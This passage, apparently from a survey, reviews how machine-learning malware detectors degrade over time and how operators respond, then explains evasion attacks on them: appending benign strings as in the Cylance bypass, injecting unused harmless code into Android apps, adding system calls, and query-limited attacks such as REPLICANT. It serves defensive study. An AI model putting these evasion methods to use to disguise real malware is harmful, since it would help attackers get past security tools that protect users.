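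*McNdroid* also tests whether more kinds of features would help. It has static features, dynamic features and features that describe how functions call each other. A disguise that changes an app's code may leave its behaviour unchanged, so one set of features could reveal malware that another misses. Combining all three raised LightGBM's score from 35.7 to 47.9 for 2018 to 2025, but made practically no difference in 2016 and 2017.

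Even the later gain is somewhat uncertain. *McNdroid* tried several ways of combining the features, and the table gives the best result for each period, but someone deploying a detector in 2014 couldn't have known which combination would do best in 2020. Separate models for each of the three sets of features also mostly agreed in 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. Combining features seems useful for slowing the decline, but it requires running every app in a sandbox, and a detector from 2013 would still perform poorly today.

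### Windows files and the zero-day claim

Detectors seem to hold up better over time on Windows, though the evidence covers much shorter periods. Pendlebury and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF documents than in Android apps. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024, about nine-tenths of them Windows programs. They trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12, where it caught 94.5% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

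Twelve weeks is too short to compare with the decade in LAMDA. Joyce and colleagues also removed near-identical files only within each week, so some test files may be close copies of training files from earlier weeks. This overlap is realistic because the same malware keeps circulating, but part of the 94.5% may come from recognising copies.

*EMBER2024* is more interesting as a test of the "zero-day" claim, which Ceschin and colleagues reject because they see a model as a kind of signature. They add that one can even convert a model into YARA rules, a common format for handwritten signatures.

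Joyce and colleagues tested the detector on two difficult groups of malware. The first contains 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. The second, which they call the challenge set, contains 6,315 files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first, though at least five unrelated products flagged each one a month or more later. Both tests used the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test data.

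| Malware in the test | Share of malware | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| All test malware | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The drop from the first row to the second overstates the difficulty of new families, because malware is much rarer in the second. A detector guessing at random would have an area of 0.5 in the first row and about 0.009 in the second, so 0.899 is a strong result. Some of the 75 families may be related to known ones, since their names come from antivirus labels.

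The challenge set is clearly harder. Its score is much lower than the second row's, even though its share of malware is more than twice as high, which should have raised the score. Age can't be the main explanation, because Joyce and colleagues drew these files from all 64 weeks, including the year the training data cover. The files had already got past a large group of products, many of which use machine learning, so it isn't surprising that another learned detector had trouble with them.

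The zero-day claim is therefore mostly right for malware from a family the detector has never seen, at least in the first few weeks after training. It is much weaker for malware that can get past existing products, which is probably what a worried customer has in mind. Ceschin and colleagues' extreme case, a file that is new in every feature, hardly arises with *EMBER2024*, because its features include file size and the frequency of each byte, which every file has. A new attack will nearly always share some features with the training data, but harmless files may have those features too.

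## Keeping a detector current: drift alarms, rejection and retraining

Operators can respond to drift by watching for signs of it, passing doubtful items to a person, retraining on recent examples, or choosing features that stay useful for longer. A single system can do all four, and most of them need a steady supply of new labels.

### Drift alarms that need labels

The most direct sign of drift is that the detector makes more mistakes. DDM, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the detector's error rate *p* over the *n* items seen so far, along with the standard deviation of that rate, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It stores *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ, the values of *p* and *s* when their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ and declares drift when the sum reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ.

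Suppose a detector makes 50 errors on its first 1,000 items, and *p* + *s* is at its lowest at that point. DDM issues a warning if the detector makes about 68 errors on the next 1,000 items, and declares drift if it makes about 81.

Ceschin and colleagues explain that after a warning, DDM trains a second classifier on the incoming items, which replaces the old one if drift follows. EDDM, a variant, measures the number of items between two errors instead of the error rate. ADWIN compares older and newer results using a statistical test whose strictness the operator sets, and it has no warning stage.

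All three methods need correct labels, and in Ceschin and colleagues' experiment, a one-day delay in getting them made ADWIN do more harm than good. When attacks are rare, a few more or fewer errors can look like a trend. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) tested ADWIN on card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with a fixed number of retrainings. In 51 of 54 settings, false alarms used up all the retrainings before the drift began.

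### Alarms that work without labels

Unsupervised drift alarms compare the features, detector scores or verdicts of recent data with those of older data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that draws a boundary around normal data. The alarm monitors the ratio of items outside the boundary to items inside. If 5 of 100 items used to fall outside and now 20 do, the ratio has risen from about 0.05 to 0.25.

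They tested this alarm and two others with four kinds of model on 20 combinations of malware families. Models retrained only after an alarm were almost as accurate as models retrained at every interval, and they required far fewer retrainings.

These alarms are limited because data can change without making the detector worse, as happened with harmless Android apps. In Dasari's payment data, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly by the second half, but performance did not consistently fall. A detector can also get worse while the data look unchanged, if the same features come to mean something different.

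A useful test of drift alarms would count the weeks between a real drop in the detector's performance and each alarm, with all the alarms set to the same false-alarm rate. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes such a test for Windows malware.

Labelling only the items that set off the alarm and retraining on those may not fully restore a detector's performance. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tested this with a model that recognises household devices by their network traffic. Performance improved substantially but did not recover fully, because the flagged traffic did not necessarily represent the new traffic as a whole.

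### Rejection

A drift alarm applies to the whole stream. Rejection applies to one item at a time: the detector abstains if its verdict looks unreliable, and the item goes to a person. Transcend, published in 2017, and its 2022 successor Transcendent do this with conformal p-values:

1. Set aside some labelled items for calibration, and don't train on them.
2. Measure how badly each one fits its class. For DREBIN, the score *f(x)* can serve, since a malicious app with a low score is a poor fit.
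3. For a new item, take the predicted class and find the share of calibration items in that class that fit at least as badly. This share is the p-value, also called credibility.
4. Reject the item if its p-value is below the threshold for that class.

For example, a detector may flag an app as malicious even though only 6 of 200 malicious calibration apps score as low or lower. The app's p-value is 3%, which is below a threshold of 5%, so it would go to an analyst. Transcendent picks its thresholds on labelled data to maximise F1 on the accepted items while rejecting fewer than 15% of items. The p-values have their usual statistical guarantee only if new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items, and drift breaks that assumption.

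CADE, from 2021, compares an item's distance from each class with the distances typical of that class's members. A neural network turns each item into a short list of numbers and learns to place members of a class close together. For each class, CADE records the centre, the median distance *m* of the members from it, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much those distances typically vary. An item at distance *d* from the centre gets the score |*d* − *m*|/MAD for that class. If *m* is 2 and MAD is 0.5, an item at distance 5 scores 6. CADE keeps the item's lowest score across all classes, and if even that is high, the item probably belongs to none of them.

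Both methods rank items by how doubtful they are, so they help only if the detector's mistakes come near the top of the ranking. Confidence can be right on average without producing such a ranking. If a detector is 90% confident in every verdict and right 90% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which verdicts to reject.

### Retraining with a labelling budget

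The same rankings can choose which items to label. In active learning, experts label a few selected items and the developers retrain on them. Chen and colleagues' 2023 system for Android malware works with a fixed monthly budget:

1. Train on a year of labelled apps.
2. Judge the next month's apps.
3. Rank them by uncertainty and have analysts label the top 50, say.
4. Add these to the training data, update the model and continue with the following month.

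Chen and colleagues saw a detector's F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months without updates. Their uncertainty score, pseudo-loss, measures how well the predicted label, treated as correct, agrees with the labels of the most similar training apps.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of choosing which items to label. The table gives average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a random forest at a false-positive rate of 1%. BADGE, the best method overall, picks items that would change the model a lot and that differ from each other.

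| Labels for new items | Android | Windows |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, no retraining | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| 1%, chosen by BADGE | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| 10%, chosen by BADGE | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| All | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| None, 10% labelled by the model itself | 78.0 | 60.3 |

On Windows, labelling a random 10% of the samples gave about 80% of the improvement from labelling everything, so most of the benefit came from simply having recent examples. Careful selection mattered more on Android, where a random 10% gave about 40% of the improvement and BADGE gave nearly 80%. With labelling budgets of 1 or 2%, some selection methods did worse than no retraining, probably because a small batch can easily be unrepresentative.

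Training on the model's own predictions did not help the Android detector and made the Windows one clearly worse. Minnei and colleagues found these predictions useful only when added to a very small number of expert labels.

The developers also have to decide how to update the model. They can train a new model on all the data (a cold start) or continue training the old one (a warm start). *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) cites evidence that neither works well when labels are very scarce.

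*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a system that sorts Windows malware into families and collects items that fit no known family. A quick update adds a provisional new family from a few labelled examples, and full retraining follows once 100 items have accumulated. The average F1 score on new families was 0.85 after the quick update and 0.94 after retraining.

### Rebuilding the features too

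Retraining the classifier may not be enough. A classifier retrained on DREBIN's old set of strings still can't take into account a function that Android introduced later.

Ceschin and colleagues measured how much it helps to rebuild the feature extractor after drift, using about 350,000 apps from AndroZoo in chronological order. They trained two adaptive random forests on the first year and used ADWIN to detect drift in both. After each alarm, they updated one forest with the original features. For the other, they rebuilt both the feature extractor and the classifier, using the apps collected since the warning. The F1 score was 65.86% with the original features and 75.05% with the rebuilt ones.

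That is a large gain for a step that needs no additional labels. The step does need the original apps, or at least all the strings extracted from them, so a company that stores only the rows of numbers computed from those strings can't do it.

### Features meant to age slowly

Developers can also try to make retraining less urgent. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, start from the observation that malware often keeps its purpose when its code changes. Two versions of the adware Airpush, one from 2014 and one from later, used different functions to run in the background, but both fetched advertisements from a web address and kept showing them.

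Ordinary training pools the apps from all months, so the model can learn to rely on a feature that works on average, even if it worked only in January. TIF divides the training apps by month and adds a penalty when the model would need different adjustments to do well in different months. This favours features that were useful throughout.

Zheng and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2014 and tested them on data from every later year through 2025. For DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, TIF raised the area under time for F1 from 0.859 to 0.928 in 2015. By 2025 the value was 0.616 without TIF and 0.654 with it, so TIF improved the detector but didn't stop its decline.

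They also combined TIF with monthly checks, updating the detector with 100 labels whenever F1 fell below 0.90. From 2015 to 2021, this took 38 updates, compared with 65 for Chen and colleagues' method. The saving is partly theoretical because computing F1 each month requires labels for the items being tested. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger can't work in real use and suggest replacing it with a measure of uncertainty.

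### Confidence over 30 months

The largest comparison of these methods uses AURORA, an evaluation framework from *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). Its October 2026 version covers ten Android classifiers, two of which have two confidence scores each, and four configurations of Transcendent, for a total of 16 combinations.

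The main dataset is Hypercube, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Its malicious and harmless apps come from the same market, in a ratio of about 1 to 9, and are dated by publication. This avoids several problems that Chow and colleagues found in older datasets. Herzog and colleagues trained all models on the apps from 2021, then gave them 50, 100, 200 or 400 new labels a month. They used the first half of 2022 for calibration and tested on the following 30 months.

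They measure the quality of a confidence ranking by its excess risk. Suppose a detector makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one is the most confident, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four predictions are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. If it is the least confident, they are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average 6%. The excess risk of the first ranking is the difference, 46 percentage points.

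The table shows some of the results with 400 labels a month. DRMD is a classifier trained by reinforcement learning. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Classifier and confidence score | F1 | Excess risk | Share of errors in the 400 least certain | Change in F1 from abstaining | Monthly trend in F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | −1.23 |
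| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (five folds) | 38.4 | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | −1.33 |
| Chen's model, ordinary confidence | 39.1 | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | −1.04 |
| Chen's model, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | −1.04 |
| CADE, distance score | 38.3 | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | −0.81 |
| TIF | 38.3 | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | −1.20 |

DRMD had the highest F1 score at every budget, but DeepDrebin, with or without Transcendent, always ranked apps by certainty most reliably. A team that picks a detector by F1 score may therefore get a worse guide to which apps its analysts should check. Even the best ranking placed less than a third of a month's errors among the 400 least certain apps, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random.

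CADE's distance score did badly because its central assumption, that errors lie far from the centre of every known class, was often wrong. Many errors were close to one. Of the 1% of verdicts the score rated most reliable, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the typical error rate over all verdicts.

Abstaining lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 combinations, and for ten at the smaller budgets. The doubtful verdicts that abstaining removes often include correct detections. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.67. It then abstains on 30 of the flagged apps, 22 of them malicious. Among the apps it still judges, it catches 38, misses 40 and raises 12 false alarms, so F1 falls to 0.59.

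If analysts judge all 30 rejected apps correctly, however, F1 for the detector and analysts together is 0.70, slightly better than before. The drop that Herzog and colleagues measured is a reason not to judge a rejecting detector by its accepted items alone, but it doesn't show that rejection makes the whole system worse. All four Transcendent configurations gained from abstaining at every budget, although their F1 scores fell about as fast as those of the underlying classifiers.

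F1 declined for every method at every budget, by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month. TIF scored almost the same as DeepDrebin and declined at almost the same rate, so it did not show the advantage it had in Zheng and colleagues' tests. In most cases, confidence also became a worse guide to which verdicts were wrong. For pseudo-loss, the chance that a wrong verdict ranked as less certain than a right one fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six. A random ranking would give 50%.

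Some of the decline may come from the features. All the models used 10,000 DREBIN features chosen from the 2021 apps, and nobody rebuilt the extractor during the test. Ceschin and colleagues' result suggests that rebuilding it could help, but it is unknown how much it would help on Hypercube.

### A decline that depends on the dataset

Herzog and colleagues also tested five of the methods on three older datasets. One of these, Transcendent, has the same name as the rejection method. The table gives results with 400 labels a month.

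| Dataset | Period tested | Highest F1 | Monthly trend in F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hypercube | 2022–2024 | 43.5 | −1.61 to −0.81 |
| Transcendent | 2015–2018 | 89.9 | −0.12 to +0.01 |
| APIGraph | 2013–2018 | 92.9 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| AndroZoo | 2020–2021 | 84.5 | +0.67 to +1.87 |

The decline was severe on Hypercube and absent on APIGraph and AndroZoo. On Transcendent it was mild, reaching about half a point a month for some methods with fewer labels. Someone who tested only on APIGraph could reasonably conclude that monthly updates solve drift, but the results on Hypercube suggest that they only slow the decline.

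The datasets differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Hypercube's malware is probably harder to recognise than APIGraph's, because its malware label requires detection by only two antivirus engines, while APIGraph's requires 15. If APIGraph's mixed sources offer a shortcut, it could also keep working for years while the malware changes. Hypercube also covers a later period, and the update procedure varied between models on the older datasets.

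Hypercube is the most realistic of the four, so its result deserves the most weight, but it is still only one dataset. To show that a new method copes with drift, researchers need to test it on data where existing methods fail.

On AndroZoo, the best detector was not the one that ranked its confidence best, but on APIGraph and Transcendent, DeepDrebin or its conformal version led on both measures. A rising F1 score also doesn't prove that a detector's confidence is reliable. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking of errors became slightly worse than random.

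### When to retrain

Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining after an ADWIN alarm or when the error rate passed a threshold. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. The study covered 3,933 runs on artificial data, loan defaults and LUFlow, a collection of network traffic that includes intrusions.

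For models that did not change between retrainings, the fixed schedule beat both kinds of alarm when drift was sudden or gradual, by as much as 27 percentage points of accuracy on LUFlow. Random variation often triggered the error thresholds and used up the available retrainings before the drift started, and ADWIN missed gradual changes. Alarms did better only when old conditions kept returning. If the model also learned from every labelled item as it arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference, but this requires an immediate label for every item, which security teams rarely have.

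Berruz Chungata and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about alarms, but they asked how many retrainings an alarm could avoid compared with a schedule that retrained at every interval, whereas Dasari gave every policy the same limit. The alarms that Berruz Chungata and colleagues used also compared the data directly, so they did not depend on a noisy error rate.

Retraining on a regular schedule therefore seems the safest default, with a drift alarm as a reason to retrain early. Skipping unnecessary retraining saves computing time, but labels usually cost more.

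### The cost in labels and analyst time

Drift is a problem that security teams manage at a running cost, and none of these methods lets them stop paying it. On Hypercube, DRMD's F1 score was 33.1 with 50 labels a month, 36.0 with 100, 40.2 with 200 and 43.5 with 400. Eight times as many labels bought about ten points, and the score still fell over time at every budget. (The smaller budgets come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate.)

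These studies measure labeling effort by the number of labels, not by analysts' hours. If an analyst needed half an hour per app, 400 labels a month would take 200 hours, which is more than one full-time job. The 10% budget that worked so well for Minnei and colleagues means far more labels on Windows. Their dataset averages over 60,000 files a month, so labeling a tenth of them would take about 20 full-time analysts at the same speed. Labels from antivirus engines cost much less, but they can be wrong and often arrive late. Herzog and colleagues' simulation assumes that every label is immediate and correct, so real results would probably be worse.

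Rejected items add to this work. Herzog and colleagues aimed for 400 rejections a month in addition to the 400 labels, so analysts could have to examine up to 800 apps if the two groups did not overlap. The number of rejections was hard to control even though they reset the threshold every month, averaging 333 for DeepDrebin and 570 for pseudo-loss. With a threshold fixed in 2022, pseudo-loss would have sent analysts 1,159 apps a month, or 38% of all incoming apps.

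## Evasion: disguising an attack from a trained detector

In evasion, the attacker changes only the malicious item, not the detector's weights, threshold or training data. Influencing the training data would be poisoning.

How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker knows:

- An attacker with full knowledge has the features, the weights and the threshold, and can work out in private whether an altered item will pass. Researchers call this a white-box attack.
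- An attacker who sees only verdicts can submit an item and learn whether the detector flags it. Some detectors also return a score, which helps much more because it reveals whether a change was a step in the right direction.
- An attacker with no access has to guess, or train a stand-in detector and hope that whatever gets past it also gets past the real one.

Many papers call every attack without knowledge of the model "black-box", so the term covers very different situations.

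It also matters how many times an attacker can query the detector. Someone who owns a copy of an antivirus program can test files against it as often as they like, but a network intrusion detector returns no result to outsiders. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls such systems "invisible", because an outsider may never learn whether the system reacted, or why. Its example is Facebook's spam defences, where rapid automated attempts trigger a separate layer and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

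### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let *z* be the malicious item, φ the feature extraction that turns it into numbers, and *f* the detector's score. The attacker looks for a change *T* such that

*f*(φ(*T*(*z*))) ≤ *t*

where *t* is the detector's threshold. *T* must be a change that the attacker can actually make, and the altered item *T*(*z*) must still do its harm. Many attacks continue after the score has dropped below *t*, to leave a margin for error.

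In image recognition, an attacker with full knowledge can solve this with the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input number affects the score. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The result is still a valid image, and if the nudges are small enough, it looks the same to people.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack detectors for malicious PDF files. They simulated attackers with increasing knowledge of the detectors and found the detectors easy to evade.

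### A detector with three features

A toy version of DREBIN shows why evasion can be easy. Suppose the detector looks for three features, adds up their weights and flags any app that scores above 0:

- the app sends text messages (+1.2)
- it reads the phone's state (+0.6)
- it has a calendar screen (−1.5)

The calendar has a negative weight because nearly all apps with calendars in the training data were harmless. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds a calendar to an app that secretly sends premium messages.

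| App | Text messages | Phone's state | Calendar | Score | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Flagged |
| Calendar added to the row of numbers | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | Passed |
| Calendar added to the app itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Flagged |

In the second row, the malware still sends its messages, but the calendar outweighs them. The calendar's weight was reasonable for apps whose authors weren't trying to evade the detector. But because the detector adds up the weights, harmless content can cancel malicious content, and an attacker can easily add harmless content. Shortcuts such as the play.google.com address make this worse, because anyone can put a web address in an app.

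In the third row, the calendar code that the attacker found also reads the phone's state, which adds 0.6 to the score and brings it back above the threshold. The attack therefore fails on the actual app, even though it worked when the attacker changed only the numbers that represent the app.

### From numbers to working programs

The feature space is the set of possible rows of numbers a model can receive, and the problem space is the set of real objects, such as apps and emails, that those numbers describe. An attacker who has found a row that would pass the detector still needs a working app that produces it, which is called the inverse mapping problem. Many different apps can produce the same row, and some rows match no working app. The gradient is also less useful here because it describes the effect of very small changes, while an app either requests a permission or doesn't.

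Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real attack has to meet:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. Adding code to a finished app is usually safe, while removing code may break it.
- Preserved semantics means that the item still does what the attacker wants. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.
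- Plausibility means that the item looks genuine to a person who inspects it. In a thesis on phishing detectors, Yuan found that users were more likely to notice altered phishing pages if they contained typos.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the disguise survives any cleaning before the model sees the item. If the defender strips out unused code, a disguise made of obviously unused code disappears.

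Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for unintended changes such as the extra 0.6. These can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

A feature-space test can still be informative. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the numbers gets past the detector, no real item will either. A successful attack on the numbers shows that the detector is vulnerable in practice only if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the numbers into a change to a real item, which is roughly true of images and rarely true of software. A failed attack is only weak reassurance, since a better search might have succeeded.

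Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that meets all four constraints. They copied code from harmless apps into malware and made sure it never ran. They attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors. The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, split at random into training and test sets so that drift wouldn't help the attack.

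The attack succeeded against both detectors on every app that the tool managed to build, a 100% success rate that excludes apps on which the tool crashed. Changing an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but this hardly mattered, because most of the resulting apps still had statistics typical of a harmless app. A thousand extra lines of ordinary code in an app may attract no attention, whereas a large change to an image is visible.

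To check that the altered apps still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues only installed them on an emulator and confirmed that they started. The malicious part probably still works, since the added code never runs, but the test doesn't prove it.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, had much the same weakness as the toy detector. The product used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers analysed it and found that it relied heavily on text strings and strongly favoured those from a particular game. When they appended a selection of these strings to malware, the product classified most of it as harmless.

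Reported success rates for the bypass differ. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight reported success with all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and says Cylance's own tests found 50%. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, and said it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The product also had other defences, such as controls on scripts and memory, so the success rate against the file classifier alone doesn't show how often malware would have got past those too.

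Finding the weakness took skill and a close study of the product, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could then use it to disguise any program they had, without rewriting it.

BlackBerry released a fix three days after the disclosure. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight. The CERT Coordination Center thought this would stop the published strings from working. It did not expect an easy solution to the general problem, because attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features.

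### Evasion competitions

Competitions test detectors against people who did not design them and want to beat them. In the 2019 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, several entrants got their files past all three malware detectors at once, according to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020). Those models were open source, so attackers could study them in full.

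The 2020 competition was harder for the attackers. They could query the detectors but saw only verdicts, and their files had to keep exactly the same function, according to the co-organiser CUJO AI. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who co-wrote *Machine Learning (In) Security*, still got past all three models. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, they used a simple re-encoding of the malware and added references to system functions that the malware never used. One of the three models was their own entry in the defenders' contest, which gave them an advantage. The winning entry in that contest, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), combined several kinds of model and defence.

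A 2021 contest used phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained its records from the organisers. Contestants had to alter ten pages, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. The detectors returned that probability, which is more than a real phisher would usually see. Four teams achieved a perfect score:

| Rank | Queries |
|---:|---:|
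| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The winners used the fewest queries but not the least effort. They were two specialists who submitted their last attempt on day 42, while one person working alone took third place and finished on day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated the work and spent little time on it. A limit on queries therefore makes evasion harder, but the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

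Later competitions have also separated attacks that change a detector's input numbers from attacks that change real objects. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a 2025 contest for Android malware detectors with separate tracks for attacks in feature space, attacks in problem space and drift. In both attack tracks, the rules allowed a detector to flag at most 1% of harmless apps. Without such a limit, a detector could resist every attack by flagging every app.

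### Disguising behaviour

A detector that watches what a program does should be harder to fool than one that reads its code, because malware has to do its harmful work at some point. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two neural networks that judge Windows programs by the sequence of system functions they call. The attack only adds calls, because removing any could break the malware.

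The main difficulty was that a program rarely behaves exactly the same way twice, so a disguise that fits one run may fail on the next. Digregorio and colleagues ran each program five times before altering it, and based the alterations on either the longest run or all five. They then ran the altered program and counted how many of the new runs the detector failed to flag.

With full knowledge of the detector, the attack worked on about 99% of recorded sequences when the researchers changed only the recording, and it needed about 30 extra calls on average. With real programs, between 57% and 99% of runs evaded the detector. The 99% figure comes from 72 of 73 runs in a test that tightly limited both the number of added calls and the choice of functions. In the broadest test, the two versions of the attack succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs and 65% of 1,571 runs, which are better estimates of how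 well the attack works in general.

To test an attack without knowledge of the target, the researchers designed the disguise against one detector and tried it on the other. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded the second detector. But that detector was weak. At its recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%, it could not reliably recognise the original malware, so the researchers used settings that flagged 10% to 33% of harmless programs, which is far too many for practical use.

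The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases, and some of the other 11% may reflect ordinary variation between runs. All the runs took place in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found that program behaviour varies much more on customers' computers, so a disguise based on five sandbox runs might work less often there.

### Twenty attempts and only verdicts

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information about Android detectors. The attacker sees only verdicts and has 20 queries for each malicious app. Before attacking, it trains a stand-in detector on different apps and practises on that. The attack program learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add and when to use a query. What it learns can also be applied to new malware and other detectors.

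McFadden and colleagues attacked seven detectors, including DREBIN's linear model and Sec-SVM, each with three different sets of features. They trained the detectors on Hypercube apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on malware from the following year, keeping only apps that every detector had caught before the attack. In the table, a matching stand-in has the same type of model, features and training year as the target, but different training apps. The other columns average over all 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target.

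| Attack | Success, matching stand-in | Success, all combinations | Average queries, all combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method, adapted | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random additions | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The last row is the most worrying for defenders. An attacker who picked pieces of harmless code at random succeeded with 59% of the malware, and choosing the pieces cleverly raised this to 79%. Much of the danger therefore comes from having a collection of such pieces and 20 attempts.

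Selection mattered far more against DRMD, the classifier with the highest F1 score in Herzog and colleagues' comparison. With a matching stand-in, random additions got past DRMD 17% of the time, the adapted older method 25%, and REPLICANT 90%. Testing DRMD only with the older attacks would have made it look fairly robust.

The results depend on the labelling. REPLICANT's average success rose to 94.1% when the researchers required at least four antivirus engines, instead of two, to flag a sample as malware. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to a larger set of test malware and to better stand-ins, since clearer examples of malware are easier to learn from.

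They calculated in advance how each piece of code would change the features, and excluded combinations that would conflict, rather than building and running a new app for every test. This made 379,680 tests possible, but it assumes that each piece has the same effect in every app. Pierazzi and colleagues had warned that side effects can differ from one app to another, so the attack might succeed somewhat less often with finished apps.

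### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on evasion has focused on methods that real attackers have little reason to use. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

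To find out what attackers do instead, they examined pages from a commercial phishing detector that compares logos and other visual features. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. The researchers went through about half of these until they found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The most common tricks were changing how the company's name was written (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping an image (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

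This is good evidence that simple evasion is common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any page disguised well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients even for the pages in the sample, because they can't tell from a page how it was made.

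The economic argument is stronger. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is not the optimisation but building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious common mark. If malware already gets past detectors by other means, criminals have no reason to pay for optimisation too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't obtain the model's gradients or easily query it, and where many features depend on each other. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

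Pierazzi and colleagues justify studying stronger attackers anyway with the usual argument that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. They add that obfuscation, the easier alternative, often arouses suspicion, while code copied from a harmless app looks ordinary.

REPLICANT's results partly reconcile the two positions. Random additions need no gradients and worked more often than not, once somebody had done the engineering that Berlin describes and built the collection of code. After that, each further disguise takes very little effort. The phishing data come from one company in 2022, and attackers' choices could change quickly if such a tool became widely available.

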